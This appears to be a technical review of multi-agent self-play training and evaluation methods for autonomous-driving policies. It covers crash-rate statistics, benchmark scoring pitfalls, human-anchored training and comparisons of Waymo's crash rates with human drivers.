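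The SMART row is the clearest evidence that the self-play driver depends on other cars driving as it does. It crashed nine times as often among SMART cars as among self-play cars, while PDM-Closed crashed about as often in both, so SMART traffic isn't more dangerous in general. PDM-Closed is an imperfect comparison because it reached its goal in only 31% of scenes and therefore met fewer conflicts. But SMART's results as the ego vehicle suggest the same conclusion. It reached its goal in over 40% of scenes in both kinds of traffic, and its crash rate rose only from 3.5% among self-play cars to 4.3% among other SMART cars.

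With unfamiliar drivers, the self-play policy still reached its goal two to eight times as often as PDM-Closed. On the benchmark's overall score, which also counts comfort and lane-keeping, it beat every non-hybrid planner in seven of the eight kinds of traffic. The exception was log replay, where SMART scored 38 and the self-play policy averaged 37.

Excluding log replay, both PDM-Closed and the self-play driver reached their goals least often among cautious cars. Some cautious cars stopped at the entrance to a junction and stayed there, which can block the cars behind them. SMART as ego vehicle crashed in 36% of scenes among cautious cars, twice its rate among aggressive ones. A test whose only unfamiliar drivers are aggressive would miss these failures.

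The hybrid tries PDM-Closed first. If each of that planner's 15 candidate paths would crash, leave the road or make no progress, the hybrid takes the self-play policy's eight most likely actions, simulates each for one second on the assumption that other cars keep their speed, and picks the best. This cut the crash rate among IDM cars from 4.0% to 0.8%, though the hybrid still crashed far more often among SMART cars than among self-play cars. A short safety check can therefore prevent some of the crashes that a private convention causes, but it doesn't remove the convention.

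### Whether more training closes the gap

Distelzweig and colleagues also tested the self-play policy at intermediate points in a 100-billion-step training run. Its crash rate was near zero throughout when it drove among copies of itself, but stayed about ten times as high among IDM cars, with no steady improvement. The gap was even larger for a second policy that was also rewarded for comfort and lane-keeping.

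They conclude that scale alone isn't enough. That is a fair reading for plain self-play, but the run was much shorter than Gigaflow's. At a tenth of a second per step, 100 billion steps are about 317 years of driving, a thirtieth of Gigaflow's 9,500 years. Some of Gigaflow's merging skills became reliable only near the end of its training.

The paper suggests Gigaflow's random reward weights as a remedy, but its own results give little support for this at the smaller scale. The normal-style driver, which trained with random weights for the same 100 billion steps, caused crashes in 3.7% of scenes among IDM cars, compared with 4.0% for the plain self-play driver. The two policies also differ in other ways, such as the actions available to them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random weights. Still, if varied driving styles alone solved the problem, we would expect a larger difference.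 Gigaflow's better transfer may depend on its scale, its wider variety of road users, or both.

### Rewarding cars for confusing their neighbours

With random variety, much of the training goes to encounters that the policy can already handle. Marvi and colleagues instead reward some cars for finding encounters that it can't handle. In each episode, half of the 32 cars are *neutral* and receive the ordinary driving reward. The other half are *probing* and also receive a reward for making their neighbours uncertain. One network drives both kinds of car, with a number as input to specify the car's role.

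To measure uncertainty, the method runs the network five times on the same observation, randomly switching off some of its internal units each time. The more the five runs disagree about which action to take and how good the situation is, the more uncertain the car. A probing car $i$ then receives the average *change* in uncertainty of its three nearest neighbours:

$$R^i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big(\text{Unc}_j(t) - \text{Unc}_j(t-1)\big)$$

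If the uncertainty of three neighbours goes from 0.10 to 0.25, stays at 0.20, and goes from 0.30 to 0.24, the reward is the average change, $(0.15 + 0 - 0.06)/3 = 0.03$. A probing car therefore gets no reward for just staying next to a car whose uncertainty is already high. As the neutral cars adapt to one behaviour, that behaviour brings less reward, and the probing cars have to find another.

Training starts with 750 million steps of ordinary driving, so that the probing cars can drive before they start to disturb other cars. Without this warm-up, the final score, which is the share of cars that reach their goal without a collision, was 0.57 points lower. In testing, every car that the policy drives is neutral. The table compares the results with those of plain self-play, each averaged over four training runs.

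| Test | Other cars | Score: plain | Score: with probing | Collisions: plain | Collisions: with probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Same policy | 99.29% | 99.41% | 1.92% | 2.25% |
| nuPlan | Log replay | 97.97% | 99.12% | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| Argoverse 2 | Log replay | 78.03% | 82.39% | 9.66% | 9.84% |

The Waymo result is again a figure from the diagonal, since the policy drives all 32 cars. Marvi and colleagues call the gain of 0.12 points significant at the 5% level, but a two-sided test on the rounded figures gives a p-value of about 0.08. The same test gives about 0.04 for the rise in collisions, so the evidence that probing made the cars crash more on these scenes is at least as strong as the evidence that it improved their score. The researchers attribute the extra collisions to failed attempts to get through.

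There is also a problem with the Waymo figures. A car that collides can't count towards the score, so the score and the collision rate should add up to at most 100%. They add up to 101.66% with probing and 101.21% with plain self-play. The paper must have measured them over different groups of cars or defined a collision in two ways.

The other two tests use maps and recordings from outside the training data, and the improvement there is larger. Scores on Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded driving, are low partly because its maps are missing road edges. The policy got better at completing unfamiliar drives, but its collision rates hardly changed, so there is no sign that it got better at avoiding unfamiliar drivers. Replayed cars also can't respond to the policy, so these tests don't show how it would negotiate with unfamiliar drivers who react to it.

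The reward contains no rule about right of way, and Marvi and colleagues acknowledge that the cars don't necessarily respect it. A car that pushes through a junction out of turn still gets the full reward if the others brake. This is a serious gap for unprotected turns, because a policy could raise its score by relying on copies of itself to give way.

The uncertainty measure may be more useful than the training method. When Marvi and colleagues sorted 113,000 drives by uncertainty, 1% of drives in the least uncertain tenth failed, compared with 15% in the most uncertain tenth. A test designer could use the measure to pick hard scenes, but uncertainty may also be low when the policy is wrong about a driver who follows an unfamiliar convention.

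### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Human drivers can also enter training as a reference for the policy's behaviour. In *human-regularised* self-play, the policy loses points for acting in ways that people wouldn't. Cornelisse and colleagues do this in two steps:

1. They train a small network, the *anchor*, to copy 30 minutes of human driving, made up of 200 recordings of nine seconds each.
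2. They freeze the anchor and train a new policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, or 63 years of driving, with a penalty for departing from it.

The quantity that training minimizes is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary self-play objective. In the second, $\tau$ is the anchor, $\pi$ the policy and $o$ an observation. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's, and $\lambda$, set to 0.075, weights the penalty. Suppose the anchor yields 90% of the time in some situation. The divergence is 0 if the policy does too, 0.37 if it yields half the time, and 1.76 if it yields only 10% of the time. A strong enough reward can still override the penalty, so the policy can learn to drive better than its anchor.

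In tests among replayed human drivers, the anchor alone completed only 37% of drives without colliding or leaving the road, while the policy trained with it completed 97%. The table compares that policy with plain self-play on 10,000 new Waymo scenes.

| Measure | Plain self-play | With 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions among replayed humans | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Leaving the road among replayed humans | 0.6% | 1.4% |
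| Drives completed without either kind of failure | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Collisions among its own kind | 1.0% | 0.2% |

At-fault collisions fell by two-thirds, but the car left the road more often, so the share of successful drives stayed the same. The success rate rose slightly, to 97.3%, with three hours of data, but fell to 94.1% with ten minutes. The remaining crashes were milder. The change in speed on impact exceeded 15 mph in 2% of at-fault collisions for an anchored policy, compared with 23% in plain self-play.

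Log replay may exaggerate the benefit, because it favours cars that keep pace with the recorded driver. The plain self-play car drove fast and was on average 13 metres from the recorded driver's position, while the anchored car was within 6. This bias can't explain the anchored car's lower collision rate among other anchored cars, which suggests that it is also more careful in general. On the 200 hardest scenes, its at-fault rate among replayed humans rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, but it still beat plain self-play.

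Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies among replayed humans, without self-play. These policies had the lowest at-fault collision rate in that traffic, 0.2% to 0.3%, but the rate was 0.8% to 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. So a policy can adapt too closely to recorded people as well as to its own copies, and if it trained among replayed humans, a good score among them is weak evidence that it can handle unfamiliar drivers.

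### Whether self-play needs human data

Supporters of pure self-play can point to Gigaflow, which trained without human recordings and transferred to three benchmarks. *TerraZero* argues that penalising behaviour unlike a human's keeps the policy from exploring beyond the recorded data. This matters most in emergencies, which recordings rarely contain. *SHRED* (2026) instead seeks more variety by training cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with its own model of motion, rewards and goals, while Gigaflow's road users all share the same basic model of motion.

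The argument for an anchor is that training against varied drivers doesn't teach a policy which convention people follow. A policy trained against a thousand driving styles may still enter a double merge with the wrong prediction of how others will drive, and it has only about six seconds to correct it. *SPACeR* (2025), which anchors self-play to a large model of human driving, warns that policies trained only to maximize reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. An anchor also requires little data, only thirty minutes of recordings.

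The two sides are closer than they sound, because Gigaflow also uses human knowledge. Its designers wrote human conventions into the reward by rewarding agents for staying in lane and penalizing them for running red lights. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine separately tuned reward terms and offer their anchor as a replacement for this manual design. But written rewards can cover only conventions that someone can state, which leaves out much of what drivers do at an unprotected turn, in a double merge or on a narrow street. For these situations, an anchor seems the better choice when the amount of training is modest. It is unclear whether an anchor is still necessary at Gigaflow's scale, since the two approaches were tested at very different scales and in different traffic.

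The following experiment could decide it:

1. Train four kinds of policy in the same simulator with the same network: plain self-play, self-play with varied driving styles, self-play with a human anchor, and self-play with both.
2. Train several copies of each with different random seeds, and save them after 10 billion, 100 billion and a trillion steps.
3. Test every saved policy with people who drive the other cars in real time, at an unprotected left turn, a double merge and a narrow street. None of the policies should have trained on these people's driving.
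4. Pair the people with one another in the same scenes, to find out how often humans crash or get stuck there.
5. Count crashes and stand-offs separately, because an anchor might prevent one and cause the other.

If varied self-play catches up with the anchored policy as training grows, human data is a shortcut that saves computing. If the gap stays the same from 10 billion steps to a trillion, human data provides something that varied self-play doesn't. Recruiting drivers from a second country would also be useful, because an anchor trained on American recordings may reflect American driving habits. With those drivers, a policy that learned to respond to each driver's behavior might do better than one that learned what behavior to expect.

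## Choosing the measures and reading the results

A test should count crashes and stand-offs separately, because a policy that crashes needs different fixes from one that gets stuck. Many published results give only one rate or one combined score, often from a handful of runs, and very different driving can produce the same number.

### How a run ends

In the SMARTS benchmark of 2023, a car's run ends when it reaches its goal, collides, leaves the road or runs out of time steps. The completion, collision, off-road and timeout rates are the shares of runs that end in each of these ways, so they add up to 100%. Publishing all four takes no extra work and lets readers check for mistakes by adding them up.

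Measuring only the collision rate favors waiting, because a car that never enters the junction won't hit anyone there. Learned policies do end up waiting. In *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which trains cars for a highway on-ramp, both the merging cars and the cars already on the highway eventually braked at 5 m/s² whatever the situation. This happened after about 7 million training episodes, so a designer who had stopped training earlier would have missed it. *CaRL* describes an older reward that rewarded the car for standing still at red lights, and some policies learned to wait through the green light for the next red one.

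The same trade-off appears in finished systems. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a layer that improves the paths of an existing planner, and tests what happens without the term that favours progress. Over 36 routes, removing this term reduced collisions from 10 to 2, but also reduced completed routes from 22 to 15. The driving score, a common measure that multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, fell from 64 to 53. The version without the term is better by collision count but worse by driving score, so a buyer would need the counts of both collisions and completed routes to see that the choice is between eight fewer collisions and seven more completed routes.

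*Learning When to Drive in Intersections* (2019) reports the success rate and the ratio of collisions to timeouts. At a single crossing, one of its controllers had 0.45 collisions per timeout and the other had 0.72, so the second controller's failures were more often crashes. The ratio is useful only alongside the success rate, since one collision and two timeouts give the same 0.5 as 100 collisions and 200 timeouts. The four plain rates contain the same information and are easier to read.

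A car may time out because it is in a deadlock, waiting for a gap that never comes, or driving slowly towards its goal. Rerunning the timed-out episodes with twice the time limit separates the slow cars from the rest. A designer can then find deadlocks in the remaining episodes by looking for at least two vehicles that stand still for, say, ten seconds, each blocked only by another vehicle in the group. The ten seconds are arbitrary, but a fixed number lets other people repeat the count.

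### Collisions per what

A collision rate also depends on whether it is calculated per episode or per car. If two of ten learning cars collide in a single double-merge episode, the rate is 100% per episode and 20% per car. Papers often call both figures "the collision rate".

Dividing by distance also changes the measured improvement. On the full set of 220 routes, the refinement layer reduced collisions from 117 to 97, or by 17%. Collisions per kilometre fell from 8.19 to 5.62, or by 31%, because the cars also got further along their routes. The per-kilometre figure is fairer here, since a car that breaks down early has fewer chances to crash. But distance is a poor denominator for a junction test, where a car can add harmless kilometres on the approach road. It is more natural to divide by the number of encounters, where an encounter is one attempt to get past another road user.

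### Fault, near misses and hard braking

Separating at-fault crashes from other crashes matters most under log replay, but both totals are worth reporting with any type of traffic. A policy with few at-fault crashes but many other crashes may be driving in ways that other road users can't predict.

Crashes are rare in a good policy, so designers also count near misses. Two definitions are common:

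- **Time to collision** is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. Two cars that meet on a narrow street at 5 m/s each, with 15 metres between them, are 1.5 seconds from a collision.
- **Post-encroachment time** is the time between one vehicle leaving the spot where the paths cross and the other arriving there.

Time to collision suits merges, car-following and head-on meetings. Post-encroachment time suits a left turn, where the turning car may clear the oncoming lane a second before the other car gets there. From that moment the two cars are no longer on a collision course, so time to collision doesn't show how close they came.

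Comparing policies takes fewer runs if you count near misses instead of crashes. If 1% of runs end in a crash, 1,000 runs give about 10 crashes, and chance typically moves that count by about 3 either way. If 20% contain a near miss, the same runs give about 200, and chance moves the count by about 13, a much smaller share of the total. But this method assumes that a policy with fewer near misses also has fewer crashes. That may not hold for a car that edges forward to find out whether the other driver will yield, since it may produce many short times to collision but few crashes.

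Hard braking, meaning deceleration above 3 m/s², should be counted separately for the ego vehicle and for the other vehicles. Frequent hard braking by the ego vehicle means it is misjudging situations and correcting late, while frequent hard braking by the others means the ego vehicle is forcing its way through. The second count catches reckless cut-ins that don't cause a crash because IDM traffic brakes in time. It works only if the other vehicles can react, and any unrealistic braking on their part distorts it.

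### Delay, including other people's

The simplest measure of delay is the time a car takes minus the time it would need on an empty road, but this leaves open how to count failed runs. Liu and colleagues, whose benchmark sends steady streams of cars across a junction without signals, average the passing time over successful runs only, which can make the better driver look slower. Suppose two policies face an equal mix of easy and hard scenes. The first crosses the easy ones in 6 seconds and crashes in all the hard ones, so its average is 6 seconds. The second crosses the easy ones in 6 seconds and the hard ones in 14, so its average is 10. Comparing times only in scenes that both policies completed avoids this problem, as does counting every failed run as taking the full time limit.

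A car can also save time by delaying others. *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (2017) compares a simple rule, under which the car goes when the time to collision is long enough, with a planner that simulates possible futures. The planner reached its goal sooner but made other road users brake and wait more often. In left turns, the rule succeeded in every run without a collision, while the planner succeeded in 99.0% of runs and collided in 0.2%.

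To measure the delay the ego vehicle imposes on other cars, a designer can run each scene twice from the same start, once with the ego vehicle and once without it, and compare the other cars' travel times. Suppose the ego vehicle saves 8 seconds by turning in front of five oncoming cars. The first loses 4 seconds and the four behind it lose 3 each, for a total of 16 seconds and a net loss of 8. This measure is always zero in log replay, because the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does.

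The 2017 paper also has a good way to compare a bold policy with a timid one. It varies each policy's level of caution and plots the collision rate against the time to cross, which gives a curve for each policy. With only one point per policy, a reader can't tell whether the safer one drives better or just waits longer. In right turns, the planner had a lower collision rate at every crossing time.

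### Right of way

A car can cross without a crash, a near miss or much delay and still have gone out of turn. To count such violations, the designer has to turn "close enough to constitute a hazard" into a number. Suppose an oncoming car is 35 metres from the crossing point at 14 m/s and the turning car will need 3 seconds to clear it. The oncoming car would arrive after 2.5 seconds, so it has to brake at about 1.6 m/s², which most drivers would call gentle. The turn is legal if a turning car may make others brake at up to 2 m/s², but it is a violation if the limit is 1 m/s². Because the count depends on the limit, it makes sense to publish it for two or three limits.

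In a double merge, neither driver has priority, so an evaluation can't count right-of-way violations. The closest substitutes are the braking and delay that the agent imposes on other drivers.

### What combined scores conceal

Benchmarks usually merge several measures into one score. In nuPlan, as *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) explains, some measures form a gate that multiplies a weighted average of the rest, so a gate of 0 makes the whole score 0. According to Peng and colleagues, severe collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and extremely low progress each bring the score to zero. The progress condition is a sensible defence against policies that wait forever.

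The rule on wrong-way driving can penalise correct driving on narrow streets. A car gets full marks if it travels less than 2 metres against traffic within a second, and none if it travels more than 6 metres. At 30 km/h, a car covers 8.3 metres in a second. Taken literally, the rule therefore gives zero to a car that correctly uses the oncoming side to pass a row of parked vans, while a car that stays behind them gets full marks for direction.

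The weights given to different measures can determine which method ranks first. *Getting SMARTER for Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Alban, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version of the SMARTS simulator with a new benchmark of turns at intersections. The table shows results for the methods AID, VCR, Drive and TF. All four measures run from 0 to 1, and the total combines them using the weights in the second column.

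| Measure | Weight | AID | VCR | Drive | TF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.10 | 0.895 | 0.958 | 0.715 | 0.956 |
| Rule compliance | 0.45 | 0.776 | 0.789 | 0.669 | 0.744 |
| Humanness | 0.15 | 0.618 | 0.532 | 0.917 | 0.620 |
| Time efficiency | 0.30 | 0.221 | 0.195 | 0.178 | 0.130 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | 0.598 | 0.589 | 0.564 | 0.562 |

"Humanness" combines ride comfort with staying near the lane centre. If it is dropped and the other weights are scaled up to compensate, VCR overtakes AID by 0.599 to 0.594. If all four measures are weighted equally, Drive moves from third place to second. The order of these methods therefore depends mostly on the weights.

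None of the four measures counts collisions. Rule compliance covers speeding, driving against the traffic and putting a wheel off the road. A collision ends the run, so the car loses whatever progress it had left to make. A car that crashes 10 metres short of a goal 100 metres away scores 0.9 for progress. Progress has a weight of 0.10, so the car loses one point out of 100. It may lose more on time efficiency, depending on the time the benchmark assigns to a car that never arrives. Alban and colleagues conclude from the low time scores that all four methods are overly conservative. That may be right, but the time score is relative to the time limit, and crashes could also be lowering it.

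A car can raise its comfort score by waiting, even when waiting is the fault a test should expose. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined the comfort score of Bench2Drive, which is the share of one-second pieces of a drive in which acceleration, turning and similar quantities stay within limits. A stationary car passes in every piece. If a car drives for 20 seconds, half of them comfortably, and then stays stuck for 60, it scores 70 out of 80, or 88%. Across eight driving systems, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time spent standing still, where 1 is a perfect match. Scoring comfort per metre driven cut the correlation to 0.06.

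They also ran a control that every designer should copy, a dummy driver that ignored its sensors, held a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the next point on the route. On a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, the dummy got a driving score of 49, while two well-known systems, UniAD and VAD, got 53 and 52. Part of UniAD's score came from the benchmark's controller, which often replaced a system's steering with an angle towards the next route point. When the researchers switched this off, UniAD's score fell to 20 while VAD's stayed at 52.

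### How many runs a rate needs

The dummy driver completed two of those ten routes without a fault and each of the two systems completed three, a difference too small to justify preferring either system to the dummy driver.

If a policy's true crash rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of ten runs without a crash is $(1-p)^{10}$. That chance is still 2.5% when $p = 31\%$, so after ten crash-free runs the usual two-sided 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends up to about 31%. The upper limit falls to 3.6% after a hundred crash-free runs and to 0.37% after a thousand.

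When some runs do end in a crash, *Wilson's interval* gives a reasonable range for the true rate. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Three crashes in ten runs give a range of 11% to 60% for the true crash rate. The stricter method used for the 31% above gives 7% to 65%. A policy with this result might be better than most of its competitors, or it might crash in more than half of its runs.

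Comparing two policies takes more runs than describing one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each policy needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

runs. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the work.

| True crash rates | Runs per policy |
|---|---|
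| 30% and 50% | 90 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 13% and 17% | 1,250 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 30% and 32% | 8,400 |

### When runs are not independent

These formulas assume that each result is a separate piece of evidence. Vehicles in the same episode aren't, because they meet the same traffic, and one crash can block the road for all of them. If $m$ vehicles share an episode and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of results is worth only

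$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If ten episodes have ten vehicles each and results within an episode have a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, the 100 results carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. At a correlation of 1, they would carry only as much as ten. A designer can estimate the uncertainty in the rate without knowing $\rho$ by drawing whole episodes at random from the set, with repeats allowed, recomputing the rate each time, and seeing how much it varies. This method is called the *bootstrap*, and it would understate the uncertainty if the designer drew single vehicles instead of episodes.

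Dependence can also help. If both policies drive from the same starting positions, with the same random numbers for the traffic, scenes that are hard for both no longer add noise to the comparison. Suppose that in 1,000 shared starts both policies crash in 110, only the first crashes in 20 and only the second in 60. Their crash rates are 13% and 17%, as in the table, but all the evidence about the difference comes from the 80 starts where only one policy crashes. With this much agreement, about 390 starts would be enough instead of 1,250. If the two policies crashed in unrelated scenes, pairing the starts wouldn't reduce the number needed, but it wouldn't do any harm.

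*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* reports a 220-route comparison in which the refinement layer raised the driving score by 13.6 points, with a 95% range of 10.1 to 17.2 from a paired bootstrap. This is solid evidence of an improvement on those routes.

Evaluating a training algorithm requires testing several policies trained with different random seeds, because the seed alone can produce a much better or worse driver. Repeated tests of a single policy don't measure this variation. *CaRL* trained an existing method, Roach, with five seeds and drove each resulting policy through the test three times. The average driving score was 22, with a standard deviation of 14 between seeds. With different training settings, the average was 33 and the standard deviation was 10. The standard error of the 11-point difference is about 8 points, so even five seeds are too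 few to be confident that the different settings helped.

Because of this, a fixed budget of test runs estimates an algorithm's average crash rate more precisely when it covers several seeds. Assume that crash rates differ between seeds with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points around an average of 15%. Testing one policy in 500 episodes estimates that average with a standard error of 7.2 points. Testing five policies in 100 episodes each reduces the error to 3.5 points, and testing them in 10,000 episodes each reduces it only to 3.1. But someone who wants to put one particular policy on the road should use the whole budget to test that policy.

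### The 2020 SMARTS experiment as an example

Zhou and colleagues tested seven learning algorithms on the two-way road, the double merge and the unprotected intersection. They ran each scenario with and without random background traffic from SUMO and scored each algorithm over 10 episodes. The table shows three of the algorithms at the intersection with traffic. PPO trains each car independently, while MADDPG and MAAC use critics that receive information about the other cars during training. The last two columns were calculated with Wilson's interval.

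| Algorithm | Collision rate | Completion rate | Neither | True collision rate, if an episode counts once | True collision rate, if 40 missions are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 24–76% | 35–65% |
| MADDPG | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 11–60% | 18–45% |
| MAAC | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 12–62% | 20–47% |

A rate of 0.45 can't come from ten yes-or-no results, so each figure must pool several cars per episode. The last column assumes four cars per episode, or 40 missions, which would fit these numbers to within rounding. The truth should lie between the two columns, depending on how often the cars in an episode succeeded or failed together.

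Such a table doesn't support ranking MADDPG above MAAC, though the usual summary would put MADDPG first, MAAC second and PPO last. Telling a 30% collision rate from a 32% one takes about 8,400 independent runs per policy. PPO's lower completion rate is more believable. If all 40 missions were independent, a gap of 25 points would arise by chance only about one time in 50, but with a correlation of 0.5 between cars in the same episode, it would happen about one time in seven.

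Running many comparisons also makes false positives likely. Seven algorithms form 21 pairs, or 126 comparisons across three scenarios and two traffic settings. Even if all the algorithms were equally good, about six of these comparisons would look significant at the 5% level, so a striking gap picked out of the results may be due to chance.

Other figures don't fit together, and a table of averages makes them easy to miss:

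- **PPO did better with traffic than without.** It completed 45% of intersection missions among SUMO's cars but only 7% when the learning cars had the junction to themselves.
- **PPO's results reverse the order of difficulty.** With traffic, it did better in the double merge than on the supposedly easier two-way road.
- **CommNet has two results for one test.** The paper gives the figures for this algorithm in the double merge in two tables, and they differ.
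- **One of DQN's pairs of rates adds up to more than 1.** A mission can't end both in a crash and at the goal. Rounding aside, the two rates must have had different denominators, or one of them is a mistake.

The first of these matters most, because extra traffic should make a junction harder. Luck is an unlikely explanation unless the cars in an episode nearly always had the same outcome. PPO's training for the quieter junction may have failed. Or identical cars may have got in each other's way, as in the two-driver game, while SUMO's cars followed right-of-way rules that settled who went first. The 7% could also be a misprint.

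*Curriculum Proximal Policy Optimization with Stage-Decaying Clipping for Self-Driving at Unsignalized Intersections* (2023) reports a similar result. It compares its method with two versions of PPO, and both had a low success rate when the ego vehicle was alone. With other vehicles present, neither version timed out, so at least some of the failures at the empty junction were presumably cars that never finished. Since there was no other vehicle to negotiate with, this points to a failure of training rather than of negotiation. It makes the first explanation for the SMARTS result more plausible, though it can't confirm it. If that explanation is right, PPO's intersection scores are weak evidence of how well independent learners negotiate.

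The figures above come from the October 2020 preprint. A later version appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Robot Learning, and anyone quoting a number should check it there first, especially the CommNet and DQN figures.

None of the three algorithms in the table came close to solving the intersection, since even the most generous reading leaves a crash rate above 10%. MADDPG and MAAC probably completed more missions than PPO in those particular runs. It's unclear whether their shared critics were the reason, because another round of training could change the result. The experiment can't rank the seven algorithms or establish which scenario is hardest. It did show that many kinds of learner could be tested on all three problems in one simulator under one set of rules, which was its main purpose. Alban, who also worked on the first version, later led a paper that named the lack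 of an established evaluation protocol as one of that version's shortcomings.

A better version of the experiment would be cheap to run today. Its designer could proceed as follows:

1. Train each algorithm with five seeds per scenario and traffic setting.
2. Drive every policy from the same 250 starting positions, which gives 1,250 episodes per algorithm in each of the six conditions, or 52,500 in total.
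3. Add the two simple check policies, one that ignores other cars and one that always waits, as controls.
4. Record all four endings for each car, the deadlocks among the timeouts, and the braking and delay imposed on others.
5. Compute every range by drawing whole episodes and whole seeds at random, and name in advance the few comparisons that matter.

At 15 seconds per episode and ten steps per second, the test takes about 7.9 million steps. Alban and colleagues measured 1,188 steps per second with ten agents on a desktop computer. At that speed, the simulation would take less than two hours, plus extra time for the policies to choose their actions and for simulating heavy background traffic. Training 210 policies would take far more computing time, so anyone who can train them has the computing resources to test them on more than ten episodes.

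## What a simulator result says about public roads

A policy could pass all 52,500 of those episodes without being tested on much of what happens at a real junction. Simulated scenes often give the policy exact information about other cars, include few pedestrians, and end at the first collision. Driverless taxis now provide a lot of evidence from real streets, but it covers complete commercial services, and the driving policy is only one part of them.

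### What simulated scenes leave out

Many benchmarks give the policy the position and speed of every nearby vehicle, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors. Suppose an oncoming motorcycle is 50 metres from the crossing point at 14 m/s, and a left turn takes 4 seconds. The motorcycle will arrive after 3.6 seconds, so the car should wait. If the software estimates its speed at 11 m/s, the predicted arrival time is 4.5 seconds and the car turns. The policy's decision was correct for the estimated speed, but the motorcyclist has to brake.

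In a scene with only cars, the quickest safe left turn starts as soon as the gap in oncoming traffic is long enough. On a real street, a pedestrian may step onto the crossing on the far side, forcing the car to stop with its rear in the oncoming lane. A careful driver therefore checks the crossing before entering the gap, but training without pedestrians doesn't reward this check. On a narrow street, a policy trained only with cars may also treat a strip of road as free when a cyclist is about to ride there.

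Lee and colleagues found that gestures are rare in ordinary traffic, so leaving them out of a simulator does little harm in most scenes. The omission matters when a police officer directs traffic at a junction, or when a van driver on a narrow street waves an oncoming car through. Local custom can also contradict what a policy has learned. In Pittsburgh, some drivers let the first oncoming car turn left as soon as the light turns green, although that car has no right of way. A policy that learned elsewhere to pull away immediately may find the turning car in its path in the middle of the junction.

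Drivers also have legal duties that don't show up in crash counts, such as giving way to an ambulance or staying out of a closed lane. A car that merges smoothly into a lane closed for road works would complete its mission in a simulator that doesn't model the closure. Other duties begin after a crash, when the simulated episode is already over. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes a driverless car run by Cruise that hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged the pedestrian, probably causing further injury.

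### Crash rates by type of crash

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver by the end of June 2026. For each of eleven crash types, it compares its own number of crashes, regardless of fault, with its estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The crash types come from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal study of the first 56.7 million miles.

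Teoh and colleagues independently compared Waymo vehicles with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. Their analysis covers about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion miles by human drivers. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read each incident report and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 64 driverless Waymo crashes, including doubtful cases. Both comparisons exclude freeways.

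The table compares the two. Waymo's counts are for crashes with any reported injury, except in the head-on row, where an airbag had to deploy. The last column covers crashes of any severity that people would report.

| Type of crash | Closest test situation | Waymo: expected at human rates | Waymo: actual | Teoh and colleagues: difference from human rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, or T-bone and angle | Unprotected turn | 404 | 15 (−96%) | −61% (−74% to −41%) |
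| Lateral, or sideswipe | Merge | 68 | 12 (−82%) | −77% (−88% to −55%) |
| Head-on | Narrow street | 13 | 9 | −55% (−86% to +38%) |
| Front-to-rear | Hesitation in traffic | 169 | 88 (−48%) | −70% (−81% to −53%) |

The intersection result is strong. If the expected count of 404 is right, the reduction is between 94% and 98% after allowing for chance. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to police. Without that correction, the expected count would be about 275 and the reduction would still be about 95%. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept had nobody inside to injure, but that doesn't explain the result. Airbags deploy in empty cars too, and Waymo had 12 intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 241 expected.

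The size of the reduction depends a lot on the human comparison group. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the correction for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area. They also count fewer of Waymo's own crashes, so the estimated reductions, 90% and 76%, are closer together than the human rates. For all cities together, the estimated reductions in injury crashes are almost the same, at 82% and 81%.

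None of the eleven types is an unprotected turn, so the intersection figure mixes turns with and without a protecting signal. The lateral figure contains no freeway merges. Head-on crashes are too few to support a conclusion, since with 13 expected, chance would produce nine or fewer about one time in six. The count also excludes cases where two cars stop nose to nose on a narrow street.

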